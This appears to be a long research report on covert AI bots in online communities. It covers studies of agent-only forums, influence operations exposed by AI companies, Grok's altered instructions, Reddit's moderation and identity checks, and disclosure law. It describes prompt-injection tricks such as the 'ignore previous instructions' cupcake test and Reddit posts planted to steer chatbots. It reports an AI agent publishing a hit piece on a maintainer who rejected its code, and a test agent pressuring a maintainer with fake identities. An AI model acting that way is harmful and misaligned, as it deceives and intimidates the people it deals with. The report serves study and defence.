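Political propaganda posts drew few propaganda comments. Political propaganda made up 6.6% of the comments under these posts, compared with 2.1% under posts that were neither political nor propaganda. Most of the other comments were not about politics. A campaign could therefore fill a small community with its own posts without getting other agents to repeat its message.

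### A year on Chirper

Moltbook was too new and chaotic to show how agents change one another over months. Chirper.ai, an older network that resembles X, is better suited for studying this. Its agents have memories and choose for themselves whether to post, reply, like or follow. Most begin with a backstory, a short description of their personality. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) covers 32,000 Chirper agents and 7 million English posts from April 2023 to May 2024.

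Hashemi and Macy used software to convert each agent's posts into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, then compared the lists. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow similar agents as dissimilar ones. This makes it hard to tell whether agents influence each other, because two connected agents may have been alike from the start. The researchers therefore tracked how similarity changed after one agent followed another. It grew about sixfold over a year, while the agents' posts became less like their backstories. Similarity also rose between connected agents among the 4,805 that had no backstory, so shared starting instructions cannot fully explain the increase.

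An agent could acquire a hidden goal from other agents without further training of its language model or a planted instruction. It reads other agents' posts, and some of that material affects what it writes next. Those agents then read its new posts. Over thousands of exchanges, these small influences can accumulate, and the agent may begin to pursue subjects that its operator never mentioned. If it came to promote one of them consistently, it would have acquired a hidden goal.

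The evidence is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it. All the agents might have grown more alike, including those with no connection, as happened in Nasim and Fay's simulations when nobody was campaigning. An update to the underlying language model could have had the same effect. Hashemi and Macy found that the agents' posts became easier to identify as machine-written over time. They suggest that this resulted from interaction, but a change across the whole platform could also explain it. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by comparing pairs of connected agents with equally similar pairs that never followed each other. Hashemi and Macy call their study descriptive and do not claim to have proved a cause.

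Another of their tests suggests the original instructions still mattered a lot. They trained a program to predict whether an agent's posts about humans were positive or negative overall. With only the agent's backstory, it scored about 80 out of 100 on a common measure of accuracy. Adding the neighbours' posts and opinions raised this to 83. For political leaning, the score rose from 64 to 69. Some of this small improvement may reflect agents' preference for following others like themselves.

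About 31% of Chirper agents wrote at least one toxic post. Four fifths of those agents received slightly less engagement on their toxic posts than on their other posts, while the remaining fifth received far more. An operator who adjusted every bot to favour whatever drew a response, as in the newspaper example, might therefore make a minority of them much more toxic while leaving most of them no worse.

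Hashemi and Macy also asked 500 agents that had posted toxic messages whether they would share the same message again. Agents first told to consider the possible harm were 43% less willing. This precaution would be easy for an operator to try, but the researchers recorded only what the agents said they would do.

### From bot-only forums to mixed ones

The risk of redirection applies most directly to ordinary platforms. An agent that reads Reddit receives strangers' text in the same way as one that reads Moltbook. If one post redirected twenty bots with different operators, they might all start recommending the same product, and the accounts would be coordinated without their operators' knowledge. An investigator who found no shared owner, phone number or creation date would have to discover that all twenty had read the same post. The Moltbook studies show that people write posts to redirect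 bots, but not that anyone has assembled such a group on a forum with human members.

The gradual convergence on Chirper might work differently on a platform that people also use. Bots that mostly read human posts could drift towards the human users' vocabulary and opinions, which would make the bots harder to notice. If bots wrote most of what they read, they might drift towards one another, as the Chirper agents seem to have done. The share of bot-written text in an agent's feed could therefore matter more than the number of bots on the platform. Hashemi and Macy leave open how their results would change if people took part.

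Bot-only forums are much less useful for predicting how people will react. Nobody on Moltbook could feel betrayed on learning that another member was a bot, and agents don't leave a forum because they are tired of the other members. The short threads also don't show how long a bot's conversations with people would last, because people ask follow-up questions and a bot instructed to answer them could keep a conversation going for days. We can infer little from the agents' hostility about its effect on human readers, who might imitate it, object to it or leave.

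Researchers could study this by recruiting people for several small forums and telling them that some members would be agents. They could vary the share of agents between forums, keep the agents' instructions the same, and run the forums for several months. They would learn most from measuring what the people wrote to one another, whether they kept coming back, and whether the agents' posts became more like the people's or vice versa.

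## Case reports: exposed operations and bots that surprised their operators

Covert bots already operate among people on X and Facebook, and occasionally an AI company, a leak or an angry target exposes one. Case reports can show what a real operator did and sometimes why. They are much weaker evidence of how common such bots are or how a community would have behaved without them.

### A service that sold opinions

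In April 2025, Anthropic announced that it had banned a customer who was using its model Claude to run political personas for paying clients. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the service had more than 100 bot accounts on X and Facebook. Claude wrote their comments and decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, depending on what the client wanted. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the accounts supported or undermined European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests, and that the personas had instructions to respond with humour when accused of being bots.

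As with the invented cookware company, the operator knew the personas' goal and the people who met them did not, but here the goal was political. Anthropic could discover the operation because the instructions passed through its servers, where it uses software to summarise large numbers of conversations and look for misuse. The messages were what Anthropic would expect from a state campaign, but it had not confirmed that any state was involved.

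According to the report, the bots "engaged with" tens of thousands of real accounts. That figure counts what the bots did and doesn't show how people responded. If the number was 20,000, each of the 100 personas dealt with about 200 accounts on average, and a single like may have been enough to count. No post went viral, but that doesn't mean the operation failed, because the operator wanted long-term contact and promoted moderate views. Automation let one service keep all the personas in character for several clients at once. Nobody has shown whether the people the bots engaged with changed what they said.

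### Bigger networks, small audiences

Anthropic later found larger operations. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine and rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which sorts influence operations into six categories by how far their content spreads. Category One content stays within one community on one platform. Four of the nine relied heavily on fake accounts.

| Operator, according to Anthropic | Fake accounts | Purpose | Category |
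|---|---|---|---|
| A French advertising agency | About 70 on X posing as news outlets, and more than 250 that commented | Whatever clients paid for | Two |
| A Turkish technology company | About 1,000 on X | Influencing Malaysian voters | Two |
| A Kenyan marketer | Not stated | Praising a minister and portraying the opposition as divided | One |
| Someone working for officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 on several platforms | Discrediting the Muslim Brotherhood | Three |

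The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 invented news sites. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. This kind of similarity reveals coordinated accounts, however well each article is written. Most of the articles attracted little visible engagement. Anthropic identified the operator but could not confirm who had paid for the articles, so the network's goal is only partly known.

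The Malaysian platform gave its accounts a period of ordinary activity before using them for politics. Its dashboard let users choose how many artificial views a politician's account should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views in support of the prime minister. Anthropic could not verify the dashboard's figures, which came from the seller's own software. Clients would have had the same difficulty and might have paid for influence that was mostly not real.

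In Kenya, the operator ordered tweets in batches of exactly 50 and told Claude to make them look spontaneous. The same template was also used to advertise shops. Anthropic began investigating after a tip from OpenAI. In the Emirati case, an internal document described the network's apparent independence as its "greatest strategic asset".

A Russian operation in the Central African Republic, which Anthropic placed in Category Four, had the widest reach in the collection. Its material aired on a local radio station every day, and it owed little of its reach to fake accounts. This supports the objection, raised against the argument about AI swarms, that easily produced text does not automatically attract an audience.

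Another operation, which Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement in exile, impersonated a real activist. An agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts from a copy of his account. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that an AI was involved. Granovetter's simulations gave friends more influence than strangers, and an operator who impersonates a friend gets that influence without months of building trust. One such account might matter more than hundreds of strangers, though Anthropic has no measurements of its effect.

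### Campaigns about data centres and tariffs

Two operations that OpenAI recently reported were elaborately prepared but reached small audiences. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China.

One group, probably part of a private Chinese company working for provincial governments, produced comments and pictures blaming AI data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills. Accounts on X posted them with links to genuine news stories, while the operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity.

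The same group created fake personas of Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, to encourage a former Chinese police officer living there to talk about American policy failures. If that had worked, a real person with followers would have delivered the message, so the personas would not have needed their own followers, and a few fake admirers might have been enough.

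The group also asked ChatGPT to edit its work reports, one of which set out a plan for Facebook. The plan called for personas with believable daily lives, a mixture of ordinary posts and paid advertisements, backup accounts, and enough separation between accounts to keep Facebook from noticing the coordination. The report is good evidence of what the operators intended, but they may have made their work look better than it was.

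The other group produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. Its users specified that the cartoons show Donald Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI put the activity in Category One, and most of the posts it found had little or no engagement.

OpenAI thinks this group belonged to a wider network on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. The accounts making that claim had not posted any text from OpenAI's models, so the evidence for the connection is weaker and rests on their behaviour. They reposted the first group's material, and accounts from both groups quoted the same tweet within a few hours.

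OpenAI also had a stake in these cases, since it was one of the targets and depends on data centres. It acknowledges that the campaign exploited concerns Americans already had. Exposing the campaign does not settle whether data centres raise electricity bills, because a covert campaign can repeat a sound argument.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* reported on accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel. Readers had no easy way of knowing that the promotion came from Russia.

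### What Meta can see

An AI company can read an operator's instructions but usually can't see what the bots do once they start posting. On Facebook, Meta can look for accounts that share a device or a manager and see whose feeds their posts reached, but it has to infer the operator's goal.

Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) analyses an early-stage Iranian operation and a domestic Pakistani one that used AI widely. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) returns to Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, to examine how its methods have changed, and separately analyses influence operations that use AI. These cases show that some of the operations Meta has to remove now use AI, but not what share of them do.

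Meta's takedowns are awkward to count over time because its publishing schedule has changed. The list in Meta (2026) shows quarterly reports up to the first quarter of 2025, then none until December, when one report covered two quarters. The report titled "First Half 2026" came out in March, so it cannot cover the whole half. Anyone who charts the number of operations by the dates in the titles could mistake a change in the reporting schedule for a change in activity.

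### The GoLaxy documents

A leak can expose an operator that no platform caught or that never used an American AI company's services. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University published findings from internal documents of GoLaxy, a Beijing company. The documents run to 399 pages, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, considers them an unusually detailed view of a Chinese company that monitors and manipulates social media.

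GoLaxy's main product in the documents is a propaganda system called GoPro. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the company claims it can aim GoPro precisely at individual users. Goldstein and Benson conclude that the system can study people's profiles and write material to suit them, adjusting as it goes. If so, two members of the same Facebook group might hear different arguments from the same persona.

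It is fairly well established that a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010 (Defense One, 2025). The claim of work for Chinese intelligence and the military comes from the company's own papers, and *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) presents it as a claim. Defense One adds that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control.

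The evidence that GoLaxy used the system is less direct. In an essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson wrote that the company was already carrying out such operations, and they have named Hong Kong and Taiwan as targets. They based this on the documents, but a company that sells propaganda has reasons to exaggerate to customers and to its own managers. The Malaysian platform's documents called it "military-grade", yet Anthropic found no evidence that it had broken into real communities. Benson told The Record that he was "very skeptical" when he first saw the GoLaxy files.

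To confirm this independently, researchers would have to match the documents to particular accounts, then show that those accounts adapted to the people they interacted with. They could look for evidence in old posts about Hong Kong and Taiwan, if the posts survive. Goldstein and Benson have published the documents, so others can check their interpretation. Until someone links the documents to accounts, they are strong evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell but weaker evidence of what its bots did. How many bots the company ran, and whether running more helped it, is even less certain.

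### Which operations come to light

These cases are not a random sample. Suppose 100 operations are under way, 80 careless and 20 careful, and companies catch 60% of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones. Public reports would then cover 48 careless operations and one careful one. Careful operations would make up 20% of the total but only about 2% of the reports, so a reader would conclude that nearly all operations are careless.

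An operator's chance of exposure also depends on how they access a language model. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computers sends no prompts to Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises such models. The company learned about this effort partly through a user connected with Chinese law enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) recounts that ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister for him, but he also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI might not have known about those operations if he had edited the reports himself.

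The company that discloses a case also decides which facts to publish. Anthropic warns that it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Both developers have an interest in showing that their safeguards work. Outsiders cannot inspect the conversations behind the reports, but they can check some published details, such as website addresses and account names, so claims that a network exists are easier to trust than claims about its motives.

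Low engagement is hard to interpret, because an operation that looks harmless may have ended early. Anthropic gives this explanation for the French agency's network, but the dates in its report suggest that early removal was not the whole reason. The operator created most of the commenting accounts in June and July 2025, and the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, so the network probably had at least four months. That is a short time to make friends on a forum, but long enough for thousands of articles to find readers if people want to read them.

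*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits campaigns that seek wide exposure but works poorly for operators who do not need it, as with the service Anthropic exposed in 2025. Bots that drove every dissenter out of one subreddit would still be in Category One if their posts never spread beyond it. The boundaries between categories are also imprecise. Anthropic put the Malaysian operation in Category Two and the Emirati one in Category Three, although it describes both as active on several platforms and could not confirm that either drew broad public attention.

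### Grok's changed instructions

Some bots have embarrassed the companies or people running them. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions for Grok, an account on X that answers anyone who tags it. That day, the account began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into its replies to dozens of posts, including some on unrelated subjects, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* (Wiggers, 2025).

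Grok's developer, xAI, called the change unauthorised. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, the company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated company policy. Whoever made it had bypassed the usual review, and Neowin (2025) noted that xAI did not name the person. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch around the clock for bad answers.

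If the statement is accurate, one person inside xAI knew the goal, but the company and Grok's readers did not. That would put the company in a similar position to the volunteer with the hiking bot, except that the goal came from an insider's edit rather than an outsider's hidden text. Outsiders could verify the strange replies, which were public, but not who made the change or whether a manager had approved it. The published instructions show what xAI says it now tells Grok, but they cannot prove that the account on X runs on the same text. Asking Grok would not have settled the matter either, because language models can invent explanations for their own behaviour.

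Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources. Two such incidents in three months could mean that the company's controls were poor, or that blaming an employee was convenient. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the May change caused Grok's remarks questioning the death toll of the Holocaust.

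People noticed the change because it was so crude. An instruction that applied only when someone asked about South Africa would have produced fewer odd replies and might have lasted for months. Unlike a network of coordinated accounts, this single, openly automated account could not pass for a crowd of independent people. But it was taking part in a great many conversations, and one edit altered them all, so it could put the same claim in front of many separate groups before any of them compared what they had seen.

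### An agent's attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent using the account crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Shambaugh judged the proposal to be the work of an AI and closed it. Willison (2026) describes how the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him, and concludes that the agent was running on OpenClaw, the same software as Moltbook's agents.

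The post said Shambaugh had rejected the code because AI agents "aren’t welcome contributors" and accused him of gatekeeping. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had searched his earlier contributions and used them to build a story about hypocrisy. The attack was public from the start, but for some days nobody knew who was responsible for the agent, and it kept running.

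The operator then came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh covered the statement in his fourth post about the affair, which is in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to free software without supervision. The Decoder reports that he denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and apologised. According to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent ran on a schedule with little supervision and used models from several suppliers. Each supplier would therefore have seen only part of what it did.

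By the anonymous operator's account, nobody chose the attack, but he has an obvious reason to say so, and only complete records of the agent's instructions and output could confirm it. 404 Media calls the bot an "alleged AI agent" and notes that many people had posed as agents on Moltbook. OpenClaw operators also write the files that set an agent's personality, so the operator could have made an attack more likely without asking for one.

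Even if the operator is telling the truth, it is too early to call this a hidden goal, because the evidence is one reaction to one rejection. The case that the agent had come to pursue acceptance by intimidation would be stronger if it had also attacked other maintainers who rejected its code. Researchers could test this safely by having the same agent submit code to volunteers who have agreed to reject it.

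The attack on Shambaugh needed only one account and had one target. The number of attacks could matter if they became common, because maintainers of free software rely on being able to decline a contribution without suffering for it, and most of them are not paid to put up with abuse. A few might start accepting poor code to avoid trouble, and others might close their projects to strangers. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an agent in one of its tests had created fake online identities to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

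## What moderators, users and platforms report: suspicion, rules and identity checks

Moderators and members usually encounter a covert bot long before any company exposes its operator. Because they know their communities, they can notice changes that post counts don't show, such as regulars no longer answering strangers. But they can report only the accounts they suspect. If a moderator notices less AI-written text than last year, there may be less of it, or the moderator may be missing more.

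### What moderators say they lose

Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed 15 volunteer Reddit moderators within a year of ChatGPT's launch. Together, they ran more than 100 subreddits, with memberships ranging from fewer than ten to more than 32 million. The researchers looked for communities that restricted AI-written content, so the interviews help explain why moderators object to it but can't be used to estimate how many do.

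Nine of the 15 moderators complained about the quality of AI writing. In r/AskHistorians, where people with expert knowledge answer history questions, a moderator had seen AI answers with invented citations that made them look well researched. Ten objected to AI writing even when it was good, because people come to their communities to read other people. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, where members write stories for practice, pointed out that members who paste a prompt into ChatGPT get no practice. One from r/changemyview asked how members could change the view of someone who had posted ChatGPT's view instead of their own.

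Lloyd and colleagues think better models could resolve the complaints about accuracy and style. Better models would not help the people who wanted to talk to a person, and would make those people easier to deceive.

Eight moderators had seen malicious uses. One from r/news described accounts that had built up karma with automated comments and then tried to sway a political story. Promoters in r/CryptoCurrency posted AI-written "research" that appeared to come from an ordinary investor.

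Three moderators said AI had added to their work because a long answer takes seconds to generate and much longer to assess. If an answer takes ten seconds to generate and ten minutes to check, someone can produce enough in ten minutes to occupy a moderator for ten hours.

Moderators can also underestimate the problem. Lloyd and colleagues recorded low concern among both r/changemyview moderators they interviewed, one of whom said trolls on the forum were easy to spot. Less than two years later, the forum's moderators learned about the Zurich experiment from the researchers who ran it.

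### Judging who wrote a post

Twelve of the moderators looked for telltale patterns in the writing. Six looked at the account's history, since a member whose post reads nothing like their replies, for example, may not have written the post. Four noticed when content departed from their community's usual style, and four used factual errors as a clue.

These methods work best against someone who uses ChatGPT carelessly from an established account. If a persona has written in one voice from the beginning, there is no change of style to notice. An operator can also train a model on a forum's comments, as the Zurich researchers did.

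Six moderators pasted suspicious text into commercial detectors, though most of those who used automated tools knew the tools were unreliable. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts said that one detector flagged every poem submitted there. The detector that Yang and Menczer tried on Twitter was also unreliable on short texts.

Mistaking a genuine member for a bot can drive that person away. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, said the team might watch an account for a while before banning it. In r/changemyview, the moderators tried to talk to the user first. This caution protects genuine members but also gives bots more time to post.

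Some people are more likely than others to be falsely accused of using AI. Lloyd and colleagues cite research in which detectors were biased against non-native writers of English, and other research in which people were more likely to suspect some social groups of using AI. Most of the moderators were confident in their methods and unaware of any such bias. One from r/AskHistorians saw nothing wrong with an expert on German history writing an answer in German and having ChatGPT translate it. But the translation might have the formal, generic style that gets other people banned.

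### More rules, mostly bans

*AI Rules?*, a separate study by Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), counted the English-language subreddits that had published rules about AI, comparing the same 227,737 communities at two dates.

| Share of subreddits | July 2023 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All, with any rules | 29.2% | 31.6% |
| All, with a rule about AI | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Largest 1%, with a rule about AI | 8.4% | 17.1% |

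The number of subreddits with AI rules more than doubled in 16 months, while the number with any rules grew by only 8%. AI rules were therefore spreading not just because more subreddits had rules, though most communities still had no AI rules. The counts also depend on the method. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman had used a rougher keyword search of the 2023 data to find moderators to interview, and it found AI rules in 20% of the largest communities. The later study used a language model to label the rules, after the researchers checked that its labels matched their own.

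The growth in AI rules is poor evidence of growth in bots. Nearly half of the rules concerned images, and subreddits about art or celebrities made up almost a third of those with AI rules, compared with 6% of those without. A ban on AI-generated portraits of actors, for example, has little to do with covert accounts. The researchers also excluded rules that banned bots without mentioning AI.

About 55% of the rules banned AI content outright, 24% banned some of it and 18% required people to disclose it. r/CryptoCurrency had first let people use AI for part of a post if they disclosed it, but many didn't, and the members decided on a ban.

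Bans on AI content also rely on honesty, since bots don't read rules, as the r/explainlikeimfive moderator remarked. Seven of the interviewed moderators said they saw less AI content after introducing rules. Well-meaning members plausibly complied, but no one independently checked whether the amount had fallen.

A few communities have rules that favor AI-generated images. According to *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), r/aianimeart accepts only AI-generated images, and r/aiArt forbids members from questioning whether someone made an image with AI.

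### Testing and accusing strangers

Some users have tried to expose bots themselves. Day and colleagues describe a user who replies to a suspicious account, telling it to ignore its previous instructions and provide a cupcake recipe. If a language model runs the account and follows this instruction, it may publicly post the recipe instead of its propaganda. This is prompt injection again, but the reader uses it to reveal a bot rather than redirect one.

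Their example is a widely shared screenshot that they could not verify, and they collected no data on how often the trick works. Suppose users try it on 100 accounts, ten of which are bots. Two of the bots post a recipe, and so do three of the 90 people, as a joke. Most of the recipes then come from people. Eight of the 95 accounts that post no recipe are bots, so not posting one lowers the chance that an account is a bot only from 10% to about 8%.

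Day and colleagues acknowledge that bots may learn to resist the trick and so seem more authentic. They also argue that testing a real person does no harm, because the request is absurd and will only confuse them. That may be true of one cupcake request, but it is less likely to be true in a forum where members routinely challenge one another.

A moderator of a political subreddit told Lloyd and colleagues that the possibility of AI writing encouraged users to accuse one another of using it, which the moderator considered uncivil. On r/Zelda, a video game forum, some members attacked people for using AI art and others attacked the critics for gatekeeping, until the same argument filled many comment sections. Lloyd and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who believed others were using AI thought worse of them and trusted them less.

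People can also call someone a bot to avoid answering their argument. The accused person has no good reply, because a patient explanation may look machine-written and a joke doesn't prove that they are human. The operator that Anthropic banned in 2025 had told its personas to respond to such accusations with humour. Møller and colleagues' experiment suggests that mistaken accusations would be common even where nobody uses AI.

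Rules against public accusations, like those in r/changemyview and r/aiArt, protect people from this treatment, but they also protect bots. Reporting suspicions privately to the moderators is probably a better compromise, because it keeps them out of the conversation, though it adds to the moderators' work.

All this is evidence that accusations happen and that moderators dislike them. Showing that they have become more common would require a count. Researchers could sample a forum's comments from each year and have people identify the accusations, which would be much easier than identifying the bots.

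### Recommendations planted for chatbots

Some marketers now write Reddit posts for chatbots to read. ChatGPT and Google's AI search often draw on Reddit because its members are supposed to give honest opinions. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reported that companies selling peptides, a broad class of compounds that includes weight-loss drugs, had been spamming r/biohackers for this purpose. Members of that subreddit discuss experiments on their own bodies.

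In *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, Jacobs reports moderators' description of how the spam works. An account with a believable posting history asks a vague question that many people have opinions about, such as whether vitamin D deserves its reputation. Real members answer, and the thread becomes busy enough for a chatbot to find it. Other accounts then mention a brand in passing. Companies have paid or otherwise rewarded some of the participants, who are real people, so these campaigns do not depend on bots.

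The members don't know that the question is part of a campaign or that it was posted mainly for a machine to read. A person who later asks a chatbot for advice may never open Reddit, and may assume that the brand appears in the answer because many independent users recommend it. The chatbot's developer doesn't know about the campaign either, and so is in a similar position to the volunteer with the hiking bot. But a program that searched the thread for hidden instructions would miss the campaign, because the thread contains only opinions.

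Marketers say the method works. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM sells this service, said in The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) that ChatGPT had cited some of the company's posts within a day. She has a commercial interest in saying so, and a chatbot can cite a thread without recommending the product in it. However, researchers at Cornell Tech have found that user posts can manipulate the answers of AI research tools. Researchers could test how often this happens in practice by asking a chatbot the same questions before and after Reddit removes a planted thread.

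Ahmed admitted that Reddit had taken down some of the posts. She kept publishing so that chatbots would always have something new to cite. Some of her customers also created and moderated their own subreddits, which would let them delete any complaints about their products.

The r/biohackers moderators responded by banning new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, which members may now discuss only in weekly threads. The rule restricts members with honest questions about side effects as much as it restricts salesmen. The moderators blamed a surge of interest in peptides and heavy use of AI as well as the planted posts. One moderator worried about punishing people who had done nothing wrong.

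### Reddit's figures for July 2026

On 6 July 2026, Reddit announced that it was using language models to look for coordinated behaviour and "artificial hype" that its older systems had missed. According to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, Reddit was catching about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, preventing 23 million views of spam and revoking nearly two million false votes.

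If all the prevented views belonged to the posts it caught, those posts would have averaged about 920 views each. Reddit must have estimated the number of prevented views, because views that never happened can't be counted.

The votes may matter more, because nine well-timed ones could lift a post a long way under Reddit's old ranking formula. Two million votes a day are enough to give nine each to more than 200,000 posts. Revoking a false vote also may not undo its effect, because it may already have attracted real votes, as false votes did in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment, and those would remain.

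Reddit also said that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20% in the first quarter of 2026. Engadget compares this with the previous three months, but The Star compares it with a year earlier. The yearly comparison is more likely to be right, because it also appears in a passage from Reddit quoted in Kumari's *Why AI-generated spam is becoming a bigger threat to online communities*. Reddit can measure exposure only to spam that it eventually recognises. If covert accounts became more convincing, the measured exposure could fall while the real exposure rose.

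Social Media Today took the 23 million views as a sign that inauthentic activity had increased significantly, but Reddit attributed the growth in detected spam mainly to better tools. Engadget reports that exposure to harmful content fell by more than 40%, while Social Media Today reports that false positives did. Both could be true, but a fall in false positives is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A 40% drop would still leave millions of people under suspicion if 10% of human accounts had been wrongly flagged, and would make little difference if only 0.01% had.

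According to The Star, volunteer community moderators were responsible for more than 52% of post and comment removals in the second half of 2025.

### Digg's closure and Reddit's identity checks

Digg, a link-sharing and voting site that hoped to compete with Reddit, closed its app in March 2026. It said it could not control a surge of bots (Jacobs, *Reddit cracks down on bots with new labels and human verification*). New sites are especially vulnerable because 500 bots would be a third of the accounts on a site with 1,000 real members, but a negligible share on one with millions. Digg's explanation is plausible, but a company that closes a product has reasons to blame outsiders, and a lack of real members could also have contributed.

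Reddit announced its own measures on 25 March in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land (2026). It introduced the "[App]" label and encouraged people to keep automated and personal accounts separate. It said it would continue to remove spam accounts, make suspected bots easier to report, and ask for proof that a person was behind some accounts.

Very fast posting or technical anomalies can trigger a check on Reddit, and an account that fails may face restrictions. Biometric Update quotes Reddit as saying that checks will be rare and will not cover the whole site. Jacobs lists Face ID, World ID, and passkeys from Apple, Google and YubiKey among the accepted proofs, but Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* describes World ID, a service that scans people to confirm they are human, as only under consideration.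 Some countries and American states may require a government document, which Reddit says it would prefer to avoid.

A passkey is a secret code on a phone, computer or security key. To check for it, a website sends a random message, which the device signs with the code after its owner touches a sensor or looks at the camera. The website can verify the signature without seeing the owner's face or learning their name. Slashdot's *Reddit Is Weighing Identity Verification Methods To Combat Its Bot Problem* quotes Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, as saying that such methods prove a person is there.

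Checking that a person is behind an account is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because that person may be the bot's operator. Someone running 34 covert accounts, as the Zurich researchers did, could pass 34 checks in an afternoon and then let the software keep posting. World ID is meant to identify each person only once, so it could prevent this if Reddit allowed only one account per person. But that rule would take away the second accounts many people keep to ask about an illness or a marriage.

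Checking an account also doesn't show whether a person wrote its posts. Slashdot quotes TechCrunch as saying that Reddit's policies allow people to write posts with AI unless a subreddit's moderators forbid it. A verified person can therefore keep posting a language model's comments. The people whom peptide companies paid to post in r/biohackers would pass the checks too. The checks probably work best against an operator with thousands of accounts, who would need to pay someone to handle the checks.

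The harm to honest users depends on how many of them Reddit suspects. Huffman wants to know that a user is a person without knowing the user's name. A passkey fits that aim, but a government document does not, even if another company handles it. Someone who posts anonymously about domestic violence might give up the account rather than risk being identified. If Reddit checked one in 1,000 of its 121.4 million daily users and 5% of those checked refused, about 6,000 people would face restrictions.

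Reddit does not seem to have published how many accounts it has checked, how many passed or how many people abandoned the check. A high pass rate could mean either that Reddit had suspected the wrong accounts or that bot operators had completed the check themselves. To learn more, Reddit could delay the check for a random half of the accounts it suspects and compare what the two halves do over the following month.

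Reddit was already removing about 100,000 accounts a day when it announced the new checks, so this figure, the best known in the announcement, is not a result of them. Help Net Security reports that the removals often happen before users encounter the accounts. The removed accounts may be cheap to replace. The lowest price Min reported for getting past a platform's registration check was 8 cents per account. At that price, 100,000 new accounts would cost $8,000, though Reddit accounts may cost more.

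### Different clues on X and Facebook

X also labels declared bots, and it has shown readers where accounts are located. Day and colleagues describe popular accounts about American politics, with names such as "IvankaNews_", that turned out to be in other countries. They say this changed how people saw the posts. Unlike Reddit's check, a location can expose a false persona even if a person writes every word. But it does not show that an account is automated, and an operator can disguise it by routing traffic through another country. It may also cast suspicion on emigrants who write about home.

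Facebook, unlike Reddit, expects people to use their everyday names on personal profiles, so a false persona there breaks its rules. This gives Facebook grounds to remove the account once someone has found it. The rule is less useful for finding the account, because the operator can invent a name and family along with the rest of the biography. It is also a greater burden on people who need anonymity than Reddit's passkeys are.

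### What disclosure laws reach

California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead Californians about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Operators can avoid liability by clearly disclosing that the account is a bot. The law applies only on large platforms and does not require them to look for bots.

Marta, the invented cook who recommends her maker's pans, would be a typical target of the law if she posted on a large platform. The law probably wouldn't cover the newspaper's bot, because it sells nothing and seeks no votes, or the Zurich accounts, which were meant to earn deltas. It probably wouldn't cover the hiking bot either, because the volunteer behind it doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

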